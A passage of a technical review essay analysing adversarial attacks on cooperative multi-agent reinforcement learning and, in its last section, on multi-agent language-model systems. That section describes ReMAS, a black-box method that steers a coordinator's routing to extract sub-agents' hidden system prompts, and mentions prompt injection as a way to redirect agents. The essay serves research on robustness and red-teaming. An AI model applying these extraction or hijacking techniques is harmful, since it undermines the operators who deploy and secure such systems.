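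The patterns come from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. Andam and colleagues generate them with Sylvester's construction, which doubles the size of the matrix at every step and therefore only produces widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When an observation has some other length, they use the largest width that fits and fill the remaining columns with zeros. Zeros keep the patterns orthogonal and within budget, but the attack leaves those features unchanged. The effect varies a good deal between tasks:

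| Task | Features per agent | Features changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, three agents | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Foraging, four agents | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Warehouse, 3 × 3 view | 71 | 64 | 90% |
| Warehouse, 7 × 7 view | 351 | 256 | 73% |
| StarCraft, 10 against 11 Marines | 105 | 64 | 61% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 Marines | 285 | 256 | 90% |

Which features the attack leaves unaltered depends on their order. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, the documentation of an adapted version of the game, describes each observation as a list of triplets, each giving an object's horizontal position, vertical position and level. Food comes first, then the observing agent, then its teammates. Two pieces of food and three agents make 15 features. If the original game uses the same order, the eight altered features are the positions and levels of both pieces of food and the agent's own position,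 and the agent still observes its two teammates correctly.

One agent also receives a pattern of all plus signs. It sees the food and itself shifted by the same amount in the same direction, so the distance between them looks right and only its teammates appear out of place.

An attacker could easily alter more features, 12 of the 15, by placing a pattern of width four next to the one of width eight, and the three agents' patterns would still be orthogonal. The published results may therefore understate how effective this kind of attack can be in the three-agent foraging tasks.

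### The experiments

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks, with teams of three to 27 agents: ten tasks in the foraging game, six in the warehouse and six in StarCraft. They trained the victims with MAPPO and QMIX, then froze the victims' weights. In the warehouse they used only MAPPO, because QMIX learns that task poorly. Most of the results they discuss are for MAPPO teams.

Each result is the interquartile mean of the returns from 50 episodes, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This keeps a few unusual episodes from distorting the result, but it can also hide damage, because an attack that ruins only one episode in five may not change the mean at all.

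For comparison, the researchers ran an attack with access to the weights, an imitation attack and several kinds of random noise. The imitation attack works through a substitute, so it needs to see actions as well as observations. The fairest noise baseline for Hadamard is Rademacher noise, which adds either +ε or −ε to each feature with equal probability. It shifts every feature by the full budget, as Hadamard does with the features it changes. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε would shift each feature by only half as much on average, so any attack would look better by comparison.

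At least one of the two attacks matched or beat imitation in six of the ten foraging tasks, despite having less information. But the comparison favours them because it takes whichever did better in each task, and an attacker without access to the victims' rewards would not know in advance which to use. Hadamard would have been a good choice in most foraging tasks where the agents see only part of the grid, since it did at least as much damage as Misalign without reading anything.

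The attacks did far more harm in the cooperative variants of the foraging tasks, where agents can never collect food alone. One would expect this whether the attacks break coordination or merely cause mistakes, because when every piece of food needs several agents, one agent's mistake also wastes the others' effort.

In the warehouse, Hadamard did more damage than Misalign when robots saw only the eight cells around them. The gap narrowed as their view grew, which fits how Misalign works, since its alignment network can learn more when the robots' views overlap more.

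The order was reversed in StarCraft. Misalign worked on all six maps, including those with many units, even though it loses access to a unit's observations when that unit dies. Hadamard barely beat random noise on several of the maps. The arithmetic of random signs predicts this, since a StarCraft observation has at least 82 features in these tasks. But Hadamard was effective in the warehouse tasks, where observations are just as long, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation.

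The persistence of the noise may also matter. Sylvester's construction always produces the same matrix, so each agent receives the same false pattern throughout the episode unless the attacker reorders the rows. A constant error keeps pushing a robot in one direction, while noise redrawn at every step may push it left and then back to the right. Testing Hadamard with fresh rows at every step, and random signs that stay fixed for a whole episode, would separate the effect of orthogonality from that of persistence.

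The researchers also tried two ways of combining the attacks, starting Misalign's search from a Hadamard pattern and rewarding it for finding orthogonal perturbations, but neither helped noticeably. They measured episode length as well as return, since a team that finishes late may still earn most of its reward.

### Selecting victims by prediction error

When an attacker can alter only some agents' observations, Misalign picks the agents whose observations the alignment network predicts with the lowest error. A low error suggests that an agent shares much of its view with its teammates, so a false observation for that agent should contradict what many of them see.

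Misalign remained effective when it attacked at least half of the team, and it weakened less than Hadamard as the number of victims fell. In some tasks, Hadamard did more damage when both attacks perturbed every agent, but Misalign did more when they perturbed only a few. Hadamard chooses its victims at random, so the difference could come from the choice of victims or from the perturbations.

To find out, Andam and colleagues let the alignment network choose the victims but attacked them with Hadamard patterns. This tests the effect of victim choice alone, and AdapAM lacks this kind of ablation. The table summarises the 84 combinations of task, budget and number of victims that they list. The extra loss is the loss beyond that from Hadamard attacks on randomly chosen victims, in percentage points of the team's normal return.

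| Benchmark | Combinations | Average extra loss | Combinations where selection did worse than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 36 | 11.5 | 4 |
| Warehouse | 18 | 6.2 | 3 |
| StarCraft | 30 | 6.3 | 7 |

Selection did better than a random choice in 69 of the 84 combinations, made no difference in one and did worse in 14, so the paper's claim that targeted Hadamard "consistently outperforms" the random version is a little too strong. The foraging average also depends heavily on one cooperative task on an 8 × 8 grid, where selection added between 33 and 58 points when the attacker perturbed two of the three agents. Without those three results, the average drops to 8.4. Still, gains of this size across three very different benchmarks are unlikely to be due to chance.

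Hadamard alone reads nothing, but selecting its victims requires more access, because the alignment network needs a recording of the whole team.

It is less clear why the selected agents are good victims. Low prediction error may mean that an agent sees the same things as other agents, or that it sees very little. In POSGGym's version of the foraging game, anything out of sight appears as (−1, −1, 0). An agent alone in a corner with a short range of sight receives this triplet for everything but itself, which is easy to predict. The rule could then favour an agent with no teammates nearby to confuse. Comparing how far selected and unselected agents are from their nearest teammate would show how often this happens.

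### Does prediction error measure coordination?

Misalign assumes that a higher prediction error means less coordination. This is reasonable in the example with the shared target, but much less so when the agents see different things.

Suppose two robots watch two unrelated crates, whose positions vary around 0.50. Neither reading contains any information about the other, so the alignment network can do no better than predict 0.50 every time. One robot sees its crate at 0.70 and the other at 0.30, which gives a squared error of 0.04 each. With ε = 0.1, Misalign shifts the readings to 0.80 and 0.20 and raises each error to 0.09. The method assumes that the harm comes from making the robots disagree, but these robots did not agree about anything to begin with. The attack has only pushed each reading further from the average, which may well harm the team for a different reason.

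A recurrent network could produce the same effect in a game where episodes are alike. If it learns the usual course of a battle, it can predict what a unit sees at step 30 without using the teammates' observations. The attack would then push every unit's observations away from what is typical at that step.

StarCraft raises the opposite difficulty. The agents' views overlap a great deal, but the team may not need those views. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose agents received only their own number and the current time step, so they could only play back a learned sequence of actions. On several of the original StarCraft maps, these teams did as well as normal ones. The researchers were able to train a good team of this kind on all but four maps.

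Teams that ignore their observations did well on two maps that Andam and colleagues also study, MMM2 and the battle of 27 against 30 Marines, although normal teams win considerably more often on the second. No observation attack could affect a team of this kind. When an attack makes a normal team collapse on these maps, the team's networks are reacting to false features, but its success without the attack may not have depended on a shared view of the battle.

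Ellis and colleagues also define meaningful partial observability, in which one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice of action, and the other agent can neither see nor infer it. Real teams need to coordinate most carefully in these situations, but an alignment network also has the least information in them, because one agent's observation does not reveal what the other has seen. Prediction error is therefore high even without an attack, and a further increase is weak evidence of whether the agents can still work together.

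Agents with different roles weaken the assumption further. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) explains that agents sharing one network can still behave differently if their inputs differ, such as when each input includes the agent's number or a clue to its role. Two robots with the same deterministic policy and identical readings would head for the same crate. They divide the work only because one sees itself closer to the left crate and the other closer to the right. An attack that makes their readings more alike could send both robots to the same crate even though it lowers the prediction error, while pushing the readings further apart raises the error and may leave the division intact.

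Roles can also change during an episode. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie et al., 2022) follows four Marines in a battle against three Zealots. The Marines behaved differently while they looked for good positions, similarly when they all fired at one enemy, and differently again when the enemy broke up their formation. Disagreement among the Marines about where the enemy stands should do the most harm while they concentrate their fire, because at other times each has its own problem to solve.

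The same researchers measured how much the agents' fields of view overlapped and found clear differences between maps. The overlap was smaller for three Stalkers against five Zealots than for four Marines against five. If Misalign works by creating disagreement, its advantage over random noise should grow with the overlap, and plotting one against the other would test this explanation.

Agreement does not guarantee safety either. If a false reading makes both lifting robots wait, the team reward falls from 10 to 0, and this shared mistake does not show up in prediction error. If the reading stops only one robot, the reward falls further, to −5.

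The most direct test would shift every agent's observations by the same amount, once in opposite directions for different agents and once in the same direction for all of them. Both versions take the agents equally far from the values they saw in training. If opposite shifts do much more damage, disagreement is the cause. If the damage is similar, Misalign works mainly because the policies are sensitive to any unfamiliar input. The test needs a task in which corresponding features have the same meaning for every agent, such as the position of food on a shared grid.

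### What the attacker still needs

Hadamard's attacker has no read access, which is the only sense in which it has "no access whatsoever", as Andam and colleagues describe it. The attacker must still know the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, and it must be able to alter the observations of every agent it attacks at every attacked step.

That write access is the most demanding requirement. Against 27 Marines, Hadamard changes 256 features for each agent, or 6,912 numbers at every time step. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) assumes much narrower write access. Its attacker reports traffic to a junction's controller and can change only the queue lengths on its own approach road. The paper treats an attack that can raise or lower every input as a reference that nobody could deploy. By that standard, the attacker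 who knows nothing in the Hadamard experiments is unusually powerful. However, the traffic attack trains a surrogate of the controller, which Hadamard does not require.

Keeping perturbed values within the legal range may not be enough to hide an attack. POSGGym's foraging game gives positions and levels as whole numbers. If the victims in the study receive them in that form, a budget of 0.25 could change a column of 3 to 3.25, a value that would never appear without an attack. Rounding every reading to the nearest whole number would undo all perturbations below 0.5, which covers four of the six budgets that Andam and colleagues tried for foraging. Rounding would not help in StarCraft, where the features are already fractions.

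A single ε also sets the same limit for every feature, regardless of what the feature means. In the foraging game, a shift of 0.75 is less than a tenth of the width of an 8 × 8 grid but three-quarters of the gap between consecutive levels. Fan and colleagues, who attack single robots, likewise apply their limit to the raw readings, before the victim rescales them. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim rescales its inputs can't tell which features the perturbation affects most.

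Andam and colleagues leave the detection and deployment of their attacks to future work. They also expect difficulties with teams whose members have different kinds of sensors. Hadamard patterns require observations of equal length, and an alignment network would have to predict, say, a camera image from a laser scan.

A defender could also train an alignment network and use it to monitor the team's observations. Misalign raises the prediction error as far as the budget allows, so a monitor that receives all the observations could raise an alarm when this error jumps. In the shared-target example, it would jump from 0 to 0.04. But the monitor has to receive each reading after the attacker alters it, and teams whose agents act separately usually have no component that collects everyone's observations.

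## Attacking through the behaviour of one team member

The Hadamard attack needs no read access, but it needs write access to the observations of every agent it attacks. An attacker without write access may still be able to change those observations by controlling something the agents watch. For example, if the lifting robot's partner loosens its grip from 0.60 to 0.44, the robot's margin falls to 3 × 0.44 − 2 × 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.03, so the robot waits. Its reading is accurate, because the partner is holding on less firmly.

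An adversarial policy is one that an attacker trains to make other agents fail through legal actions of this kind. A check for falsified readings would find nothing wrong. The budget ε does not apply either, so a change of 0.16 is allowed, although it would have exceeded the budget of 0.10 in the earlier example. Instead, the environment limits what the attacker can do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that pedestrians and other drivers affect what a self-driving car's camera sees, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

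### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues studied two-player games between simulated robots, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The victims were agents from a published collection. Their developers had trained them against past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attacker controlled the opponent and could play against the victim as often as it liked, but could not read its weights.

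Because the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, the game reduces to a single-agent learning problem, as it did for Lin and colleagues with their fixed teammates. When the attacker takes action a_α in state s, the chance of reaching state s′ is

T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν)

where T is the game's own transition rule and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions a_ν. The attacker doesn't need to know either factor. It acts, sees what happens, and receives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victims had needed, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

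In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. To test whether the sight of the blocker caused the fall, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the blocker won.

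| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker but won almost every time against the adversarial one. The adversary was useless as a blocker, and its success depended on how the runner's network reacted to its posture. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain that success, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of these games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent.

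The attack was weaker in sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. The attack was weaker still when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is harder to attack when fewer of its input features depend on the opponent (15 for the ants, compared with 24 for the humanoids). But the change of body also changes how easily a wrestler falls, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features.

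Legal moves can also defeat much stronger players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a leading Go program. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. An attacker may therefore need a learning algorithm to find a weakness but not to exploit it.

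### Predicting the victim

An adversary's own games provide little information about how the victim behaves in situations those games haven't reached. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) adds an imitator, a network that learns to predict the victim's next action. The adversary receives this prediction along with the state. The imitator trains on the same principle as AdapAM's proxies, but alongside the adversary, so its examples include the victim's reactions to the attack. A strengthened version of the imitator also learns to resist the adversary, so it imitates a somewhat better player than the real victim.

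The table gives the adversary's win rates over 1,000 games. APL, which Guo, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, rewards the adversary for its own gains and for the victim's losses.

| Game | Gleave and colleagues | APL | Imitator | Strengthened imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shoot-out | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
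| Sumo, ants | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Imitation helped most in humanoid sumo and not at all in *You Shall Not Pass*, where APL did slightly better. In ant sumo, a normal opponent won 39 per cent of its games, far more than any of the attacks did. Bui and colleagues explain that the victim can easily force a draw in that game, so the adversaries learned to draw as well.

In another test, the trained adversaries could not see the victim. In humanoid sumo, the imitator-based attack still won 69 per cent of its games, while the two older methods won at most 1 per cent. This shows that the imitator-based adversary relied on the predictions, though it still received information about the victim indirectly, because the imitator could see it.

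*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no model of the victim. The attacker receives a bonus for exploring, for example by reaching states it has rarely visited or by behaving differently from its own earlier versions. The only information it uses about the victim's reward is whether the victim succeeded. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the attacker learned to intercept the runner and won 83.91 per cent of games. A victim that loses to competent blocking has a different weakness from one that falls over when it sees its opponent lying on the ground, even if the win rates are similar.

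Win rates from different papers are not comparable. The 2019 method had a win rate of 86 per cent in its original paper and 56 per cent in the comparison by Bui and colleagues. The original figure is for the best of five training runs, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why teams are different

In a zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, so if an adversary pushes the victim below that minimum, the victim's policy has a flaw. A team has no such guarantee. If one robot refuses to lift the crate, the other cannot earn the reward of 10 and can do no better than wait and earn 0. Gleave and colleagues left cooperative games aside because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in them.

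Changing a teammate's behaviour also isn't enough, because an attack that influences the teammate more can do less damage. If the lifting robot's partner loosens its grip, the robot waits, and the team earns 0 if the partner waits too. If the partner instead grips firmly and then doesn't lift, the robot lifts as it would have anyway, and the team earns −5.

With more than two agents, an attacker's influence becomes hard to trace, because drawing one unit out of position changes what all the others see, and their reactions change what the first unit sees next. Li and colleagues designed Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) to deal with these difficulties. AMI gives the attacker a bonus for moving its teammates towards target actions, which a second learner chooses because they should harm the team.

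### A bonus for influence

AMI first trains a network to predict each victim's next action from the current state and the current actions of all the agents. The attacker can then estimate how a victim would have reacted if the attacker had acted differently.

Let x be the attacker's action at one time step and y a victim's action at the next. A common measure of the link between them is mutual information,

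I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

for a given state and given current actions of the victims. The entropy H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures how uncertain the victim's action is when the attacker's action is unknown. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known.

AMI keeps H(y) and drops H(y | x). Li and colleagues argue that H(y | x) rewards conformity, because the attacker can change its own behaviour much more easily than the victims' fixed policies. It would therefore learn actions that fit what the victims were already going to do. H(y) averages over all the actions the attacker might take, so the attacker can't raise it that way.

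But the retained term does not measure influence either. Suppose the attacker flips a coin to choose left or right. One victim copies the result, and another ignores the attacker and flips its own coin.

| | Victim copies the attacker | Victim flips its own coin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the victim's action | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy once the attacker's action is known | 0 | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0 |

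The retained term is one bit in both cases, although the attacker fully controls one victim and has no effect on the other. Only the dropped term distinguishes the two. Using entropy could also lead the attacker towards situations in which the victims are already undecided, perhaps because the choice doesn't matter.

The coin example also casts doubt on the argument for dropping the second term. A victim that ignores the attacker produces no mutual information, however the attacker chooses its actions, so conformity alone earns no bonus. Another defect of mutual information as a bonus is that it gives nothing to an attacker that always moves left, even if this always ruins the team, because an action that never varies carries no information. This may be why a mutual-information bonus often did worse in the experiments than no bonus, and worse still as the researchers gave it more weight.

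### What the target actions add

High entropy means that the victim's action probabilities are close to uniform. Formally, H(y) equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between those probabilities and the uniform distribution. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a target action for each victim. For discrete actions, the bonus becomes

B = −Σᵢ ‖p̄ᵢ − 1(targetᵢ)‖₁

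where p̄ᵢ is the list of predicted probabilities for victim i's next action, averaged over what the attacker might do, and 1(targetᵢ) is a list with a 1 for the target action and zeros elsewhere. The attacker's total reward is rᵅ + λB, where rᵅ rewards damage to the team and λ is a weight. With λ = 0, the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues.

If the target is "left", the two victims no longer look the same to the attacker:

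| Victim | Attacker's policy | Victim goes left | Entropy | Bonus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the attacker | Flips a coin | 50% | 1 bit | −1 |
| Copies the attacker | Always left | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the attacker | Always right | 0% | 0 | −2 |
| Flips its own coin | Anything | 50% | 1 bit | −1 |

Against the copying victim, an attacker trained with an entropy bonus would learn to choose its direction at random, while one trained with the targeted bonus learns to go left every time, which is useful if going left hurts the team. Against the other victim, B stays at −1 whatever the attacker does, so the bonus gives the attacker no reason to prefer one action over another. The targeted bonus still doesn't measure influence, because the attacker would earn the full score against a victim that always goes left regardless of what the attacker does.

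The value of the bonus therefore depends on the choice of targets. In AMI, a second reinforcement learning agent, which Li and colleagues call the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses them. It operates only during training, when it sees the global state and tries to maximise the damage to the team.

It is unclear how the oracle learns which targets work. In the published equations, once the attacker has acted, neither the damage nor the next state depends on the target. A target has an effect only later, by changing the bonus the attacker learns from. Li and colleagues describe this effect as implicit, but their update rule doesn't attribute it to particular targets. The case for the oracle therefore rests on the experiments. On one StarCraft map and one simulated robot, either removing the targets or restoring the dropped entropy term weakened the attack. On the robot, restoring that term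 made the attack weaker than Gleave and colleagues' method.

### Twelve simulated tasks and ten robots

Li and colleagues attacked MAPPO teams in six StarCraft tasks and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks. They compared AMI with three adversarial-policy methods from two-player games and with a multi-agent observation attack, which they adapted by letting it choose its agent's actions freely. They used the same code and network structure for every method and tuned each one's settings. Over five training runs with different random seeds, AMI did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks.

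On a map with ten Marines against eleven, the attacker lured some of its teammates back at the start of the battle. The team split into two groups, and the first to arrive faced the whole enemy army alone. The Marines also fired at different enemies instead of concentrating on one at a time. Both failures were consistent with the oracle's targets, which early on sent two Marines north and others east, and later assigned the Marines different enemies. The targets were less definite for a Marine that the attacker could barely influence, which amounts to discouraging its best action without favouring a particular alternative.

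The test with real robots used ten e-puck2s, small wheeled machines that started at random positions in an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. The attacker had learned to maximise the distances between them, and the researchers ran each method ten times. On a scale based on those distances, AMI scored 5.43 points higher than the next best method, and its advantage over each of the other methods was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

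Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the remaining nine robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine left the group and joined the adversary. If the score counts every pair of robots, this raises the number of separated pairs from 9 to 16 out of 45, because two robots are now away from the other eight instead of one being away from the other nine. The paper doesn't report in how many of the ten trials a robot followed the adversary, so the evidence that the attack can do this is stronger than the evidence that it does so reliably.

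### Influence or a missing teammate

An attacker that takes over a team member also deprives the team of that member's help. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that AMI's experiments don't show whether the victims failed because the adversary influenced them or because they had lost an ally. It reports that even one team member acting at random can severely raise the failure rate. Lin and colleagues' results for a Stalker acting at random support this.

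The objection applies more to the total damage than to AMI's advantage over its rivals. Every method in the comparison removed the same agent from the team, so the missing ally can't by itself explain why AMI did better. But AMI's attacker could do more damage without having more influence on its teammates. In StarCraft, AMI's reward counts allied losses, and its attacker eventually walked up to the enemy to get itself killed. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the attacker may control one joint of a running robot and can slow the robot down by moving that joint badly.

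The robots in the arena provide the clearest evidence that the adversary influenced its teammate. Nine robots can gather without the tenth, so a missing team member doesn't explain why the victim drove off with the adversary. For StarCraft, one could test the same team with one Marine idle, acting randomly, trained without the influence bonus, or trained with it. Comparing the two trained Marines would show how much the bonus adds, and comparing the idle and random ones would show how much a useless ally differs from a disruptive one.

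Another way to meet the objection is to add attackers to a complete team, so that a loss can't be due to a missing member. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao et al., 2024) trains six or eight Marines to fight an equal number of enemies, then adds one or more traitors to their side. The traitors can't shoot the other Marines, but they can collide with them and push them out of formation. A fair baseline would be an extra Marine that moves at random, since the victims have never trained with a larger team.

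The traitors also receive a novelty bonus, because they find it hard to tell which of their own movements cost the team reward. The bonus uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output, so a large prediction error means that the state is unfamiliar. If Φ(s) is this error, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, provided that Φ counts as zero at the end. The traitors can't change that amount, so the bonus guides their exploration without changing which policy is best. AMI's bonus lacks this property. With a large λ, the attacker may accept less damage to the team in order to move the victims towards their targets, and the attack did become weaker when λ was too large.

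The paper on neutral agents goes further and uses attackers from outside the team. These are bystanders, such as other cars on a motorway, that share the victims' environment but take no part in their task. Bystanders can't see the victims' rewards, so the method defines damage by two visible signs of failure, harm to the victims and delay in their task. A recurrent network learns to estimate these at every step from what the bystanders observe, and is trained so that its estimates add up to the total for the episode.

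| Task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed team (MMM) | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victims | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim | 72% | 28% |

Both driving tasks used three adversarial cars, and in StarCraft the attack grew stronger with more bystanders. The table doesn't separate skilful interference from simple obstruction, since three cars parked at a junction would also cause delays. A comparison with bystanders that stand still or move at random would help distinguish the two.

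A team can suffer less from several attackers than from one. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies defectors that, unlike saboteurs, compete with one another for a larger share of a common resource. A lone free-rider was the worst case, and its advantage almost disappeared once two or more agents defected, because less cooperation was left to exploit.

### Who could control a team member

Critics also object to AMI's assumption that the attacker can control a team member. Chen and colleagues, who developed AdapAM, doubt this, as does the neutral-agent paper, which argues that the attacker must either plant a spy in the team or hack one of its members, and in most cases can't be sure of doing either. Li and colleagues reply that an attacker can join an open system as an ordinary participant, or hijack an agent already in the team.

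AMI's experiments are closer to hijacking a team member than to joining an open system. The victims trained with one fixed set of partners, and the attacker then replaced one of them. The designers of a computing cluster that accepts outside workers would presumably train it to cope with unfamiliar partners, and a team trained that way might react quite differently to a stranger. AMI's results are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone who joins an open system could disrupt it. They may also understate what a hijacker could do, because a captured robot might expose weights that the whole team shares, and AMI doesn't use weights.

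Controlling one team member is also a reasonable way to model faults, which can occur without an attacker. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) trains teams to withstand such faults. A learned "switcher" chooses which agent malfunctions, and a separate policy then controls that agent while the rest of the team carries on. This policy either acts randomly, like a worn actuator, or is trained to do as much damage as possible. A team that can withstand only random faults may still fail when a fault happens to resemble an attack, for example when a broken robot keeps blocking the same doorway.

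*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) gives the attacker more power than AMI does. A hidden group of agents sees the whole team's planned actions before anyone carries them out, and can then replace its own. "Byzantine" traditionally describes components that appear to work while behaving wrongly. The paper attributes such behaviour to malfunction, deliberate deviation or silent compromise. Its example of compromise is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. This could let an attacker redirect a team member without breaking into the machine that runs it.

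## Attacks on systems of language-model agents

Prompt injection works only if the planted text reaches the intended model and still has its effect there. This is often the hard part in a system of several language models, because the coordinator may send a user's request to a different sub-agent or reword it on the way. Unlike an attacker who edits the observation a robot's policy receives, an attacker who writes to a coordinator does not know exactly what the sub-agent will read.

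Attackers also have to search differently in text, because words can't be changed in small numerical steps. They have to try whole alternatives and compare the results. An attacker who can read one model's weights can use gradients to shortlist promising word changes, but must still test each one. Without access to any weights, the attacker can have another language model write the candidates and reward it for those that work.

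### Routing success and attack success

Routing success is the share of attempts in which the coordinator calls the sub-agent that the attacker wants to reach. Attack success is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's final goal. If the goal depends on that one sub-agent, then

attack success = routing success × success rate among the attempts that arrive

Suppose an office assistant has a coordinator and separate agents for search, coding and translation, and an attacker wants the translation agent to reveal its hidden instructions. Of 100 attempts, 60 reach the translation agent and 20 of those succeed. Routing success is 60 per cent, attack success is 20 per cent, and a third of the attempts that arrive succeed. The translation agent resisted 40 attempts and never received another 40, but without the routing figure a reader might conclude that it resisted all 80.

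A coordinator may also rewrite a request, either shortening it to the part that fits the sub-agent's job or restating it in plainer terms. This can remove whatever made the attack effective, even if the coordinator has no instructions to look for attacks.

### Recovering hidden instructions

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) presents ReMAS, an attack designed to overcome both obstacles. The attacker tries to recover a sub-agent's system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that define the agent's role. During the attack, the attacker knows only the sub-agent's name or general function, but can send queries to the system and read its final responses.

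ReMAS trains two attacker models by reinforcement learning. The first rewrites an existing attack prompt to make the sub-agent more likely to reveal its instructions. The second embeds the result in a longer request, so that the coordinator calls the right sub-agent and forwards the text with little change. Both learn from a reward based on the similarity of two texts:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

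For the first model, the two texts are the sub-agent's response and its true instructions. If the instructions have 40 words and the response reproduces them with ten missing, the similarity is 0.75. For the second model, the two texts are the one the attacker wanted the coordinator to forward and the one it did forward. The reward is zero if the coordinator calls the wrong sub-agent. Half of each reward depends only on whether the lengths match, so a response of the right length earns half the maximum even if every word is wrong.

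The tests used seven types of sub-agent, with 100 attempts on each. The coordinator always had three sub-agents to choose from, and every sub-agent had instructions to refuse requests for its system prompt. All of them ran on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares ReMAS with AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of three earlier attacks designed for single models.

| Sub-agent | AutoDAN-Turbo, routed | AutoDAN-Turbo, extracted | ReMAS, routed | ReMAS, extracted |
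|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52% | 16% | 99% | 89% |
| Search | 54% | 18% | 100% | 62% |
| Music generation | 73% | 25% | 98% | 89% |
| Question solving | 58% | 28% | 99% | 82% |
| Translation | 73% | 21% | 99% | 80% |
| Video generation | 64% | 14% | 100% | 86% |
| Writing | 63% | 26% | 99% | 76% |

The other two attacks, PAIR and TAP, reached the right sub-agent in 12 to 36 per cent of attempts and extracted its instructions in at most 11 per cent. Choosing at random among the three sub-agents would reach the right one a third of the time, so these attacks hardly steered the coordinator.

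### How much the coordinator gets in the way

On average, AutoDAN-Turbo reached the right sub-agent in 62 per cent of attempts and succeeded in 21 per cent, or about a third of the attempts that reached it. With perfect routing and the same success rate on arrival, it would have extracted the instructions 34 per cent of the time. ReMAS averaged 81 per cent. Better routing therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 60-point gap between the two attacks. The rest arises after routing, either because the coordinator changes ReMAS's text less or because the sub-agent is more susceptible to it.

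Jia and colleagues don't report how closely the forwarded texts matched the originals. They also tested three kinds of system without a coordinator, using only ReMAS's first attacker model. The figures are extraction rates averaged over the seven types of sub-agent.

| System | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with sub-agents | 6% | 21% | 81% |
| All agents answer, and a model picks the best response | 21% | 32% | 52% |
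| A model picks the most suitable agent | 33% | 73% | 80% |
| One agent answers, and others review the answer | 47% | 79% | 88% |

In the last two systems, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more than twice as often as it did with a coordinator, even counting only the coordinator attempts that reached the right sub-agent. ReMAS's lead over it shrank to less than ten points. This suggests that rewriting hinders AutoDAN-Turbo more than misrouting does. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in other ways. For example, when several agents review an answer, each may leak something.

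ReMAS did worst against systems in which all the agents answered and a model picked the best response. In these systems, a response that leaks instructions presumably has to compete with ordinary refusals, so a check on outputs may be harder to overcome than a check on inputs.

Jia and colleagues also replaced the model behind the system without retraining the attackers. Routing success stayed at 99 to 100 per cent with all four replacements, while average extraction fell, ranging from 48 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B to 64 per cent with Mistral-7B. Routing probably transfers well because any competent coordinator should send something that looks like a translation job to the translation agent. Extraction depends on what a model does when a request conflicts with its instructions, which varies more between models.

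### What the extraction rates leave open

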